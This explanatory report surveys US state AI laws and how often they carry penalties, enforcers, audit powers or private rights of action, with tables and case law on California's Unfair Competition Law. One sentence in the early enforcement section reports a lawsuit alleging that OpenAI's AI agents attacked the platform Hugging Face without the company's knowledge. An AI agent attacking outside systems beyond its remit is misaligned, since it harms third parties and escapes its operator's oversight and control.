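# How often enacted AI laws carry real penalties or enforcement mechanisms

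## What makes a law enforceable?

Artificial intelligence laws are rules that legislatures write for the people and companies that build, sell or use AI systems. Some only create a study commission or set rules for how a government agency buys software. Others require private companies to do things like tell customers that they are talking to a machine or publish a summary of the data used to train a model. In the United States, these requirements come mostly from the states. Congress had not enacted comprehensive AI legislation by July 2026, as the trade publication PYMNTS noted in *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026).

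A legal duty does not by itself change what a company does. An enforcement mechanism is any legal means of making the company comply, such as a fine, a court order, a private lawsuit or an inspection. These mechanisms vary widely in how much they burden the company and how much work they require from the state, and a statute can include a severe one that nobody ever uses.

### From breach to payment

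A breach costs a company money only after someone notices it, a person or office with the legal authority and enough staff to act takes up the case, a court or agency imposes a sanction, and someone collects the payment.

How hard a violation is to detect depends on what the law requires. If a company must publish a document, anyone can check online whether it has. If it must follow its own safety plan, most of the evidence is on the company's servers. Outsiders sometimes find or suspect a breach before the state takes any public action. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of violating SB 53, California's safety law for the most capable AI models, with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it was complying. Even the company may be slow to find out. According to a lawsuit California filed in November 2026, OpenAI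 said it learned that its AI agents had attacked the hosting platform Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it.

Companies litigate whether officials have the authority to enforce a law. The Orange County District Attorney sued several drug companies, alleging that they had delayed a cheaper version of a cholesterol medicine. The companies argued that a county prosecutor could not seek penalties for violations elsewhere in the state. The trial court rejected this argument, a divided appeals court accepted it, and the California Supreme Court ruled for the prosecutor in *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court* (2020). That ruling came more than three years after the suit began, and no court had yet decided whether the companies had done anything wrong.

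Enforcement also depends on staff. An office with few lawyers must choose which cases to pursue, and its backlog grows when the legislature adds duties without adding money. The cover page of California's complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides the Attorney General, the state's chief legal officer.

Even after a violation is proven, the penalty can vary. Under the California statute at issue in *Abbott*, the judge may consider how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted, whether it was willful, and the defendant's net worth. After judgment, the company may appeal or be unable to pay. Many cases settle before judgment for less than the maximum penalty.

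### The kinds of sanction

A civil penalty is a fine that a court or agency can impose without a criminal conviction. The money goes to the state, not to the people harmed. Utah's 2024 AI law requires some businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI, and the state's consumer protection agency can fine those that don't, according to a legal overview on JD Supra.

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. In a California case from the 1990s, a plaintiff asked for an order forbidding a supermarket chain to sell cigarettes to children. An injunction doesn't itself impose a fine, but under the statute in *Abbott*, intentionally violating one carries a penalty of up to $6,000. An order that forces an AI company to withdraw a product may hurt the company more than any fine.

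Criminal penalties follow a prosecution and conviction, and they can include prison. For example, selling cigarettes to minors is a crime in California. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, a higher standard than in civil cases.

A private right of action lets people sue when someone harms them by violating a statute. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, also from 2024, gives this right to people whose voice or likeness someone copies without permission. A singer can sue the maker of a tool whose primary purpose is such copying, recover her actual losses and ask the court to have the copies destroyed. She doesn't need a state official to take up her case, but she has to pay a lawyer or find one who will work for a share of the winnings.

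Audit powers help regulators detect violations rather than punish them. They let a regulator demand records, test a system, or require an outside audit. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* that it had served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, in its inquiry into incidents involving the company's models. But a regulator may not get the evidence it demands. In its later *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the office alleged that OpenAI had replied to its subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

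### When an AI law names no penalty

Some AI laws impose a duty but have no enforcement provision of their own. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, to publish a high-level summary of their training data. LawAI, a legal research institute, expects enforcement to come through the state's Unfair Competition Law, probably at the Attorney General's discretion.

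California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is an older, general consumer protection statute that officials can apply to AI products. It prohibits "any unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent business act or practice." California courts read "unlawful" to mean that the UCL "borrows" violations of other laws and makes each of them an unfair business practice, for which a plaintiff can sue under the UCL itself. A developer that doesn't publish the summary AB 2013 requires therefore also violates the UCL, and the Attorney General can sue under the UCL and ask the court for money and an order to publish.

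A UCL claim can borrow another law's rules even after a legislature has repealed that law's own right to sue. *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) concerned the federal Truth in Savings Act, which regulates what banks tell customers about their accounts. Customers could sue for damages under the act for about ten years, until Congress repealed that provision. When customers later brought a UCL claim over the same disclosure rules, Bank of America argued that they were reviving a right Congress had abolished. Two lower courts agreed, but the California Supreme Court allowed the claim.

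The Supreme Court did not, reasoning that the customers were enforcing the UCL and that the federal act served only to define what counted as unlawful. The court also relied heavily on a clause Congress had left in place that preserved state laws consistent with the act. Under the decision, a UCL suit still fails if another provision actually bars it or clearly permits the conduct. Silence in the other statute is not a bar, so AB 2013's lack of an enforcement provision does not make it unenforceable.

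The remedies available under the UCL depend on who sues. A private person can sue only after losing money or property, and can win only an injunction and restitution, meaning the return of what the business took. That rules out most people with a grievance about a missing data summary, since few of them will have lost money because of it. Public prosecutors can sue without showing such a loss, and only they can seek civil penalties. *Civil Penalty for Violation of Chapter*, section 17206 of the California Business and Professions Code, caps those penalties at $2,500 for each violation.

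The effect of a $2,500 maximum for "each violation" depends on how a court counts violations. If a missing summary is one violation, the most a court can impose is $2,500, which no large AI company would notice. If each of a million users counts as a separate violation, the maximum is $2.5 billion, though a judge must weigh the circumstances and would be unlikely to impose anything close to that. Legislators have not raised the $2,500 figure recently, and a 2021 amendment that gave more county lawyers the power to sue left it unchanged. By contrast, a table of remedies from the California Attorney General's Office lists between $5,500 and $11,000 for each false claim for payment from the state, adjusted for inflation, plus triple damages.

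Legislatures can also make the connection to consumer law explicit. Colorado's AI act, as first passed in 2024, classed a violation as a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer protection act. It ruled out private suits, which California partly allows, and let only the attorney general enforce the law. This is called exclusive attorney general enforcement.

Prosecutors can use general statutes where no AI law applies, because these statutes also cover unfair and deceptive conduct that no other law forbids. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Florida's 2026 suit against OpenAI alleges the company falsely assured users its product was safe, and that state officials pointed to Florida's ban on unfair trade practices. California also sued OpenAI, under its Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and public nuisance law. But "unfair" is a vaguer standard than "publish this document by this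 date," so a company has more room to argue and cannot know in advance exactly what it must do.

### The expected penalty

Economists often reduce deterrence to one line:

expected penalty = probability of being penalized × amount of the penalty

In theory, a company that cares only about money will comply when the expected penalty exceeds what it would save by breaking the law. A one-in-ten chance of paying $1 million, for example, is an expected penalty of $100,000.

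To get the probability, multiply the chances of the four steps, which are that someone detects the breach, that an enforcer then acts, that a sanction follows, and that the state collects. If any one of these chances is low, the overall probability is low too. Doubling a fine does nothing if nobody can detect the breach. It may do little if the enforcer has no lawyers to spare, though a bigger fine can make a case worth bringing.

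The formula leaves out a good deal, most of which encourages compliance. A company under investigation pays lawyers and loses staff time even if it wins. It may have to refund customers, or an injunction may force it to change a product. Its reputation can suffer long before a court rules. Fortune reported the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex while any penalty was still hypothetical, and later moved OpenAI's denial higher in the story. Some managers also feel obliged to obey the law whatever the penalty.

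Other omitted factors weaken deterrence. A penalty that arrives after five years of appeals deters less than one due next month. Managers also have to guess how likely a penalty is, and they may guess zero if they have never heard of anyone paying one.

### Three meanings of "unenforced"

People who call an AI law unenforced may mean quite different things, and each calls for a different repair.

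When people call a law unenforceable, they may mean that its text contains no sanction. AB 2013 states no penalty, though California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) can probably supply one. xAI treated the duty as binding and sued to block the law, arguing among other things that the state was forcing it to give up trade secrets. A judge refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). By July the dispute was before a federal appeals court, where the Knight Institute argued for transparency, in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

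Or they may mean that nobody has visibly used the law. A law has no public enforcement if it is in force but no fine, lawsuit, settlement or order under it is publicly known. Such a law may still carry large penalties. SB 53 allowed penalties that could run into the millions of dollars, but it had been in force for only about six weeks when the watchdog accused OpenAI in February 2026. Six weeks without public enforcement is almost no evidence that a law is unenforceable, though five years would be somewhat stronger evidence.

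The complaint may instead be that the penalties are too small to matter. In that case, an enforcer can sue, win and collect, but the company carries on as before because paying costs less than complying. A single $2,500 penalty against a company worth billions would be an example. A higher maximum penalty or an injunction might help, but more investigators would not help much.

### What public records leave out

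Outsiders can count lawsuits, settlements and published orders, but these are only part of what enforcers do. The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, even a potential one, into the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation. Seven months later, the office chose to announce its subpoena of OpenAI. If it hadn't, the public might not have learned of that demand for records.

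Officials can also put pressure on a company by talking with its executives. In September 2025 Attorney General Rob Bonta said he had talked with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about harm to children who use chatbots, and that he was "encouraged" by what the company had done since a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The public knows about the talk because Bonta described it in an interview, reported in Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). It is hard to say whether the talk itself changed anything at OpenAI, because the company was already facing the lawsuit.

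Some laws almost guarantee gaps in the enforcement record. A cure period lets a company avoid a penalty by fixing a violation after receiving notice. If the company does so, the law has worked, but there may be no case to count. Companies that comply out of caution, before receiving any notice, leave even less evidence of the law's effect.

The number of public cases is a minimum for enforcement activity, because some warnings and fixes may never become public, though they shouldn't be assumed without evidence. It is also a poor guide to compliance, since a law with no public cases could be one that everyone obeys or one that nobody checks. Telling which requires evidence from outside the courts, such as a count of how many companies have published what the law requires.

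## How many enacted AI laws in the United States carry a penalty?

Most enacted AI laws place no requirement on AI companies. The ones that do usually carry a penalty. Of 24 prominent laws that bind private businesses or people, 22 specify a sanction or refer to one in an older statute. These figures depend on how "AI law" and "penalty" are defined, and the organizations that list AI laws use different definitions.

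### Laws that bind private companies

*2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), from the bill-tracking company MultiState, counts 136 AI-related bills that states had enacted by late November 2025, out of 1,136 introduced. MultiState defines "AI-related" broadly enough to include study committees, education budgets and tests of self-driving cars. Only 26 of the 136 put a specific requirement on private developers (companies that build AI systems) or private deployers (companies that use them in their business). MultiState's year-end update, *2025 State of State AI Policy*, raised the totals to 144 laws out of 1,208 bills, and 28 of those laws bind private companies.

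Of the other 116 laws, 27 require nothing of anyone and 22 apply only to government bodies. The remaining 67 mostly restrict deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. Louisiana, for example, allows 5 to 30 years in prison for knowingly distributing a sexual deepfake without the subject's consent, according to the *U.S. AI Law Tracker*, which the law firm Orrick updates monthly. But deepfake laws mainly punish the people who make or spread the material, so a count of every AI law with a penalty would greatly overstate how far legislatures have regulated AI companies.

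A count over a longer period gives a smaller share. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, examined 276 state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025, using data from MultiState and the National Conference of State Legislatures. Hayden started with 2023 because its legislative sessions were the first after ChatGPT's release. Only 33 of the laws (12%), from 12 states, contained rules specifically for developers or deployers. A low number helps Hayden's argument against the Trump administration's claim that states are creating a dangerous patchwork of rules. The memo cites MultiState's 26 laws for 2025. If the 33 include all of them, only seven date from 2023 and 2024, so most are too new to have much of an enforcement record.

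The Future of Privacy Forum, a research and advocacy group, uses narrower criteria. Its *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) describes 28 laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 that directly or indirectly affect private developers and deployers. One is federal and the rest are state or local. The Forum's chart, *Enacted AI Legislation*, lists them all, so readers can look up the penalty for each.

Only 14 of MultiState's 26 laws appear on the Forum's chart, two of them as amendments to older laws. The missing laws include California's law on pricing algorithms and New York's law against software that helps landlords coordinate rents. Counts of AI laws enacted in 2025 also vary widely. Of the 210 bills the Forum tracked that year, 20 had passed, according to *The State of State AI* (2025). New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159 AI laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State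 AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

### Records of penalties

No public dataset appears to code penalties in a way that makes them easy to count. AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, tags documents by themes such as risks and governance strategies. A second editor has yet to review the tags on its entry for *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024). The *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) marks which bills require measures such as risk assessments, labels or outside review, but has no column for penalties.

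Orrick's tracker comes closest, with a column headed "Enforcements & Penalties." Its entries are short notes rather than codes, so someone has to read each one and decide what counts as a penalty. Some give a dollar amount, while others read "Existing penalties apply" or "N/A," and many don't name the enforcer.

### Penalties in 28 laws

The table below matches Orrick's entries to the 28 laws on the Forum's chart. Orrick covers 26 of them. The other two are the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, on intimate images published without consent, and a Delaware resolution.

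The first 14 rows are laws with a maximum fine in dollars, starting with the highest fine for a first violation. Next are eight laws with some other sanction, two that impose a duty but have no stated sanction, and four that impose no duty on companies. "Not listed" means that neither Orrick nor the Forum names an enforcer, though the statute may name one.

| Law | Who is bound | In force | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
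|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act (A 6453) | Large frontier developers | Jan 2027 | $1 million; $3 million for later violations | Not listed |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Jan 2026 | $1 million per violation, for large developers | Attorney general |
| Colorado SB 205 | Developers and deployers of AI used in major decisions about people | Jan 2027 | $20,000 per violation | Attorney general (2024 version) |
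| New York S 3008C | AI companion operators | Nov 2025 | $15,000 per day | Attorney general |
| Nevada AB 406 | AI providers; mental health professionals | Jul 2025 | $15,000; discipline for professionals | Licensing authorities, for professionals |
| Texas HB 149 | Anyone building or using AI for banned purposes | Jan 2026 | $12,000 if curable; $200,000 if not; up to $40,000 per day if it continues | Not listed |
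| Illinois HB 1806 | Therapists; anyone offering therapy, including by AI | Aug 2025 | $10,000 per violation | Not listed |
| Minnesota HF 4757 | Companies that profile consumers | Jul 2025 | $7,500 per violation | Not listed |
| California SB 942 | Providers of generative AI | Aug 2026 | $5,000 per violation | Not listed |
| Connecticut SB 1295 | Companies that control personal data | Jul 2026 | $5,000 per violation | Not listed |
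| Texas SB 1188 | Health care practitioners | Sep 2025 | $5,000 if negligent; $25,000 if knowing; $250,000 if for financial gain | Not listed |
| Utah SB 149 | Businesses and professionals using generative AI with customers | May 2024 | $2,500; $5,000 for violating an order | State consumer protection agency |
| Utah HB 452 | Mental health chatbot suppliers | May 2025 | $2,500; $5,000 for violating an order | Not listed |
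| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Jul 2023 | $500; $1,500 for later violations | City consumer and worker protection department |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbot operators | Jan 2026 | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Injured people |
| New Hampshire HB 143 | Chatbot operators, toward children | Jan 2026 | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation | Child or parent; attorney general |
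| Tennessee HB 2091 (ELVIS Act) | Anyone copying a voice or likeness; makers of tools for doing so | Jul 2024 | Damages | Person copied |
| Maine LD 1727 | Businesses using chatbots with consumers | Sep 2025 | Set by Unfair Trade Practices Act | Not listed |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Employers | Jan 2026 | Set by Human Rights Act | Not listed |
| California AB 3030 | Clinics and other health facilities | Jan 2025 | Existing sanctions | Existing regulators |
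| California AB 489 | AI developers and deployers | Jan 2026 | Existing sanctions | Health licensing boards |
| Federal TAKE IT DOWN Act (S 146) | People who publish intimate images; online platforms | May 2025; platforms May 2026 | Criminal penalties for publishing | Federal prosecutors, for the crime |
| California AB 2013 | Generative AI developers | Jan 2026 | None stated | None named |
| Montana SB 212 | Operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure | Apr 2025 | None stated | None named |
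| Arkansas HB 1876 | No duty: decides who owns AI output | Aug 2025 | None | None |
| California AB 316 | No duty: removes a legal defense | Jan 2026 | None | None |
| California AB 1008 | No duty: clarifies a privacy definition | Jan 2025 | None | None |
| Delaware HJR 7 | No duty: sets up a testing program | Jul 2025 | None | None |

The table corrects several errors in the Forum's chart. The chart labels Utah's HB 452 as a Senate bill, dates Minnesota's 2024 law to 2023, and lists the RAISE Act under the number of a later amending bill. Its start dates for Colorado's act and California's SB 942 are out of date because legislators postponed both laws, and its start date for AB 489 is a year too late. As of early December 2026, every law in the table except Colorado's and the RAISE Act was at least partly in force.

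Of the 28 laws, 22 (79%) carry some sanction. Excluding the four that impose no duty on private companies raises the share to 22 of 24 (92%). If only a fine with a dollar maximum counts as a penalty, the shares fall to 14 of 28 (50%) and 14 of 24 (58%).

A few of these classifications are debatable. MultiState treats AB 316, which stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm on its own, as a mandate on developers. Adding it would lower the share from 92% to 88%. MultiState leaves Montana's law off its list of private mandates, although the law requires some infrastructure operators to adopt a risk management policy. Dropping Montana's law would raise the share from 92% to 96%.

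The Forum chose these laws for their importance to companies, so they aren't a random sample, but the laws it left out look similar. Orrick's tracker covers five of the 12 laws that appear only on MultiState's list, and all five carry a sanction. Legislatures seldom impose duties on AI companies, but when they do, they usually include a way to punish violations.

### How large the penalties are

The maximum fines in the table range from $500 for a first violation in New York City to $3 million for a repeat violation of the RAISE Act. Of the 14 laws with a dollar maximum, 12 set it at $20,000 or less for a first violation of the least serious kind. The other two are the laws on frontier developers.

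Some of the largest penalties for misusing AI come from older bodies of law. California's AB 325 extended the state's antitrust law to certain pricing algorithms. Criminal penalties under that law can reach $6 million or double the gain or loss from the violation, whichever is greater. New York made it a felony to help landlords coordinate rents through software, and a corporation can be fined up to $1 million.

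Comparing maximum fines requires knowing whether they apply per day or per violation. New York can seek up to $15,000 a day from an AI companion operator that, for example, has no protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. At the maximum rate, the total would pass SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation on the 67th day and reach about $5.5 million after a year. In Texas, a violation of HB 149 that continues for 30 days could add up to $1.2 million to the initial fine. Daily fines suit duties that a company can ignore for months, because the total fine grows with each day of delay, but they add little when the harm happens only once.

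The total owed under a per-violation fine depends on how a court counts violations, though some statutes cap it. Nebraska's 2026 chatbot law sets a minimum fine of $1,000 per violation and a maximum total of $500,000 per operator. Georgia's allows up to $10,000 per violation, and Orrick lists no cap. If a court counted each user as one violation, an operator that broke the rules with 10,000 users could owe up to $100 million in Georgia but no more than $500,000 in Nebraska.

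### California's AB 2013

Of the two laws in the table with a duty but no stated penalty, AB 2013 affects far more AI developers. The governor signed the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) in September 2024. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, the codified text, required developers of generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 to post documentation about their training data by January 1, 2026. They must do so again before each new release or substantial modification made available to Californians, whether or not users pay. Among other things, developers must describe where the data came from, roughly how many data points it contains, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal information.

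Orrick lists the law's penalty as "Not specified." Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, add that the law assigns no agency to enforce the duty and does not provide for audits or verification. The same legislature did set a penalty in SB 942, also from 2024, which allows $5,000 per violation for failing to provide hidden labels or detection tools for AI-generated content.

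The Attorney General can probably use the Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Because the duty applies to every release, a developer that skipped the summary for ten releases would have broken the law at least ten times. If a court counted one violation per release, the maximum penalty would be $25,000.

Complying could cost a developer much more than that, because disclosing the use of copyrighted books in a summary may help authors sue. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally prefer the small risk of a penalty for not disclosing to the larger risk of a copyright or privacy lawsuit.

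The largest developers nevertheless posted disclosures. OpenAI published a short document that mentions public data, data from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Google posted a similarly brief statement covering all its generative AI services and acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item on the statutory list. The researchers judged that none of the three disclosures was specific enough to guarantee protection for personal data or copyright.

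California's AB 2013 would be easier to enforce if it named an agency to enforce it and stated a fine, but it would also need a more exact duty and a way to verify what developers disclose. After industry objected to the bill, lawmakers replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and allowed general ranges for the number of data points, so a vague summary may comply. Outsiders also can't check most of the required facts just by using the model, so a false summary might go undetected.

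### New laws in 2026

Tech Policy Press reported that states enacted 109 AI laws in the first half of 2026, down from 121 in the same period of 2025. Lawmakers in 45 states had introduced more than 1,500 bills, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Engine, which advocates for startups, found that legislators had moved from broad frameworks toward narrower rules for particular products and uses. Colorado, for example, rewrote its broad AI act before it took effect. The new version focuses on what developers must tell deployers, and what deployers must tell consumers, about automated decisions.

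Chatbot laws carry sanctions most consistently. Orrick's tracker lists 2026 laws on companion or conversational chatbots in at least 12 states, and all of them carry a sanction.

| State and bill | In force | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| New York S 9051 | Jan 2027 | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| Rhode Island S 2195 | Jan 2027 | Up to $15,000 per day |
| California SB 1119 | Jul 2027 | Up to $5,000 if negligent, $15,000 if intentional; some suits by harmed children |
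| Georgia SB 540 | Jul 2027 | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Idaho S 1297 | Jul 2027 | $1,000 per violation up to $500,000, or actual damages if greater |
| Iowa SF 2417 | Jul 2026 | Actual damages or up to $1,000 per violation, with a $500,000 limit |
| Nebraska LB 525 | Jul 2027 | At least $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 in total |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Jan 2027 | Private suits for actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
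| Colorado HB 1263 | Jan 2027 | Consumer protection law |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Jan 2027 | Consumer protection law |
| Hawaii SB 3001 | Jul 2026 | Consumer protection law |
| Washington HB 2225 | Jan 2027 | Consumer protection law |

California's bill strengthens SB 243, the previous year's companion chatbot law, which let injured people sue but, according to Orrick, set no fine payable to the state. New York's attorney general will also be able to ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, and losing a model could hurt an AI company far more than a $25,000 fine.

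Colorado, Connecticut, Hawaii and Washington classed violations as unfair or deceptive practices instead of writing a new schedule of fines. AEI's *More Than 1000 AI Bills Later* found that the 113 consumer protection bills introduced in 2025 also largely relied on existing rules against such practices. This approach saves drafting and gives enforcers a statute they already know, but readers can't tell the penalty for a violation from the AI law alone.

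Fines in the new workplace laws are much smaller. California will allow fines of up to $500 per violation for using AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotions, and $500 for relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. Employers that fail to disclose that AI or other automation caused a mass layoff face fines of up to $500 a day. Pricing laws tend to carry larger fines. Maryland set fines of up to $10,000 for a first offense and $25,000 for later ones when grocers or delivery services use a shopper's personal data to charge that person more. In New Jersey, landlords who use software to fix rents will face fines of up to $100,000 or $500 per day of violation, whichever is greater.

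Like AB 2013, some other 2026 laws specify no penalty. Orrick lists no specified penalty for California's SB 503, which requires developers and users of clinical AI to make reasonable efforts to reduce bias, or for a Connecticut rule that employers tell the state whether layoffs are related to AI. A Rhode Island law that requires health care providers to notify patients when AI documents their visits also has none.

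Most of the 2026 penalties do not apply yet. Of the 12 chatbot laws, only Hawaii's and Iowa's had taken effect by early December 2026. Six more take effect in January 2027 and the other four in July 2027. Congress could still override them, though the law firm Epstein Becker Green considers that unlikely in the near term (*AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up*, 2026).

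## Who can investigate a violation, and who can sue?

Three of the 28 laws on the Future of Privacy Forum's chart let people sue over a violation, though one of the three is unclear on this point. Most of the others leave enforcement to public officials, who can act only on violations they learn about. How much they learn depends on whether they can demand records, test an AI system themselves or make a company hire an outside auditor.

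### Private suits under the 28 laws

The table sorts the laws by who can bring a case. Its sources are the Forum's chart, Orrick's tracker and the text of some of the statutes.

| Who can enforce | Laws | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Injured people (private right of action) | California SB 243, New Hampshire HB 143, Tennessee HB 2091 | 3 |
| Attorney general only | Colorado SB 205 (2024 version), Texas HB 149 | 2 |
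| Attorney general, perhaps not exclusively | California SB 53, New York S 3008C | 2 |
| Another public body | California AB 489 and AB 3030, federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, Nevada AB 406, New York City Local Law 144, Utah SB 149 | 6 |
| Whoever can enforce an older statute | Illinois HB 3773, Maine LD 1727 | 2 |
| No enforcer listed | California AB 2013 and SB 942, Connecticut SB 1295, Illinois HB 1806, Minnesota HF 4757, Montana SB 212, New York RAISE Act, Texas SB 1188, Utah HB 452 | 9 |
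| Nobody, because companies have no duty | Arkansas HB 1876, California AB 316 and AB 1008, Delaware HJR 7 | 4 |

Three laws in the chart (11%) include a private right of action. They make up one in eight of the 24 laws that impose a duty. Counting Illinois and Maine could raise the total to five, because both states put their AI rules under older statutes, on civil rights and unfair trade practices, that let individuals sue in some circumstances. The count leaves out claims by whistleblowers who suffer retaliation.

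Only the attorney general can enforce the Colorado and Texas laws. According to JD Supra, only Utah's consumer protection agency can enforce that state's SB 149. For another 16 laws that impose a duty, neither the Forum nor Orrick mentions whether individuals can sue. Some of those statutes may settle the question. If they don't, individuals usually can't sue, because American courts rarely allow private suits that a statute doesn't provide for. California's Unfair Competition Law is a partial exception.

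Legislatures added more private rights to sue in 2026, including the one in Oregon's chatbot law. California temporarily banned toys that contain companion chatbots and will let anyone injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000. Utah will let people sue services that generate and distribute fake intimate images of them. The California and Utah laws take effect in January 2027.

### Suing over a chatbot

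California's SB 243, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), gives a right to sue to any person "who suffers injury in fact as a result of a violation." The law covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors to take a break.

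"Injury in fact" is a term from the law of standing, the rules on who may bring a case. It means a real harm to the person suing, not just a general objection to how a company behaves. The Unfair Competition Law also requires a loss of money or property, but SB 243 does not, so a teenager who suffered psychological harm could sue without having paid for the chatbot. The right to sue isn't limited to users, so a parent could try to sue over her own injury.

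The plaintiff must also connect the harm to the violation. Suppose an operator has no suicide protocol, and a user injures himself after telling the chatbot that he plans to. He can argue that a referral to a crisis line might have stopped him. Someone who was only denied the required warning that chatbots may not suit some minors would struggle to show an injury. A plaintiff who relies on the special rules for minors must also prove that the operator knew the user's age.

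A plaintiff who wins under SB 243 can get an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law doesn't define how to count violations. If a child chats for nine hours without a reminder, a court might count one violation or three, so the minimum would be $1,000 or $3,000. Few lawyers would take a case for a share of $3,000, which makes the award of fees important. If the injury is serious, actual damages could be far higher, and the plaintiff can also bring other claims, such as negligence.

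An article in the National Law Review called this private right "a game-changer," because California's earlier law on undisclosed bots relied on state enforcement.

New Hampshire's HB 143 is narrower, applying only to online services whose sole purpose is open-ended conversation with AI. They may not knowingly direct a communication to a child that is intended to encourage certain imminent acts, including self-harm, illegal drug use, sexually explicit conduct and violent crime. The child, a parent or a "next friend" (an adult who sues on the child's behalf) can sue the operator. They must show that the violation "proximately caused" the damage, meaning that the two are connected closely enough for the law to hold the operator responsible. The minimum is again $1,000 per violation. But *2025 State AI Laws Expand Liability Raise Insurance Risks* notes that the law does not expressly make the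 losing company pay the family's legal fees.

A violation is also harder to prove in New Hampshire than in California, where a plaintiff can point to a missing protocol. A New Hampshire family has to prove knowledge and intent, even though no employee chose the chatbot's words.

HB 143 also seems to contradict itself. In the text published by the New Hampshire legislature, one paragraph gives the attorney general "the sole right of action for a violation of this section." The next makes the operator liable to the child. A company could argue that only the attorney general can sue. The family could answer that courts try to give every provision some effect, that liability to a child means little if no child can enforce it, and that "sole" therefore excludes only other public officials. The family's reading seems more plausible, and both the Forum and Ryan and colleagues treat the law as allowing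 private suits. Still, the first family to sue may have to spend time and money litigating the question.

### Leaving enforcement to the attorney general

Texas's HB 149 prohibits developing or using AI for certain purposes, such as intentional unlawful discrimination. Only the attorney general can bring a case under it. A Texan who believes a company built a system to discriminate against her can complain to the attorney general's office, but she can't sue under HB 149 even if the office does nothing.

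Colorado had to explicitly rule out private suits in its 2024 act, SB 24-205. According to JD Supra, the act treated violations as deceptive trade practices, which people can generally sue over.

When an AI law excludes private suits, an injured person may still be able to sue under another law. Colorado's 2026 rewrite makes clear that developers and deployers can be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws when an automated system materially influences a decision. A rental applicant rejected because of her race could sue for discrimination even if software had scored her application. But under the 2024 enforcement rule, she could not sue solely over the landlord's failure to tell her about the software.

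### The argument over private suits

Supporters of private suits argue that public enforcers are too few and too slow. An attorney general's office enforces hundreds of laws besides those on AI, and it may take years to bring a case. Private suits add enforcers without adding to the state's payroll. They also let a case go ahead when an elected official would rather not sue a large local employer. And damages, unlike civil penalties, go to the people harmed, which matters to families when chatbot users harm themselves or die by suicide. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited such cases in its analysis of SB 1119, a 2026 chatbot bill.

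Opponents reply that private lawyers choose cases for the likely payout, so they may ignore a serious violation that has not yet hurt anyone. The law firm note on JD Supra favors agencies because they can set priorities and adjust to new technology. Utah's AI office, for instance, can offer reduced fines and time to fix violations to companies that test products under its supervision. This is a good argument for agency enforcement if the agency uses its powers. If it never brings a case or issues guidance, companies learn little about what the law requires and victims get nothing.

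The main argument against private suits is that they can make technical breaches ruinously expensive. If 100,000 users could each claim $1,000 because an operator left out a required notice, the operator would face $100 million in claims even if nobody had suffered much harm. It might settle a weak case to avoid that risk. Critics often cite suits under Illinois's biometric privacy law as a warning.

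Vague definitions add to companies' risk of being sued. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that it may be open to interpretation whether repeated conversations with a customer make a chatbot a "companion" under SB 243. A company with a general-purpose chatbot might not know the law covers it until someone sues.

Supporters answer that legislatures can limit these costs without abolishing private suits. The injury requirement in SB 243 should exclude most of those 100,000 users. Iowa's chatbot law caps the total at $500,000 per operator. SB 1119 lets children sue only over certain provisions and only if they suffer actual harm, while fines cover other violations. The bill's title, listed in LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), shows that it amends a different section of SB 243 from the one that grants the right to sue, so that right remains intact.

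It is also unclear whether AI laws will lead to many lawsuits. The 2024 JD Supra note predicted that private cases would be limited in scope and poorly suited to class actions, in which one plaintiff sues on behalf of many people. A claim under Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for example, depends on whose voice or likeness someone copied. Courts had also dismissed many early class actions that used older legal theories against AI companies. One judge said such a suit raised "policy grievances that are not suitable for resolution by federal courts."

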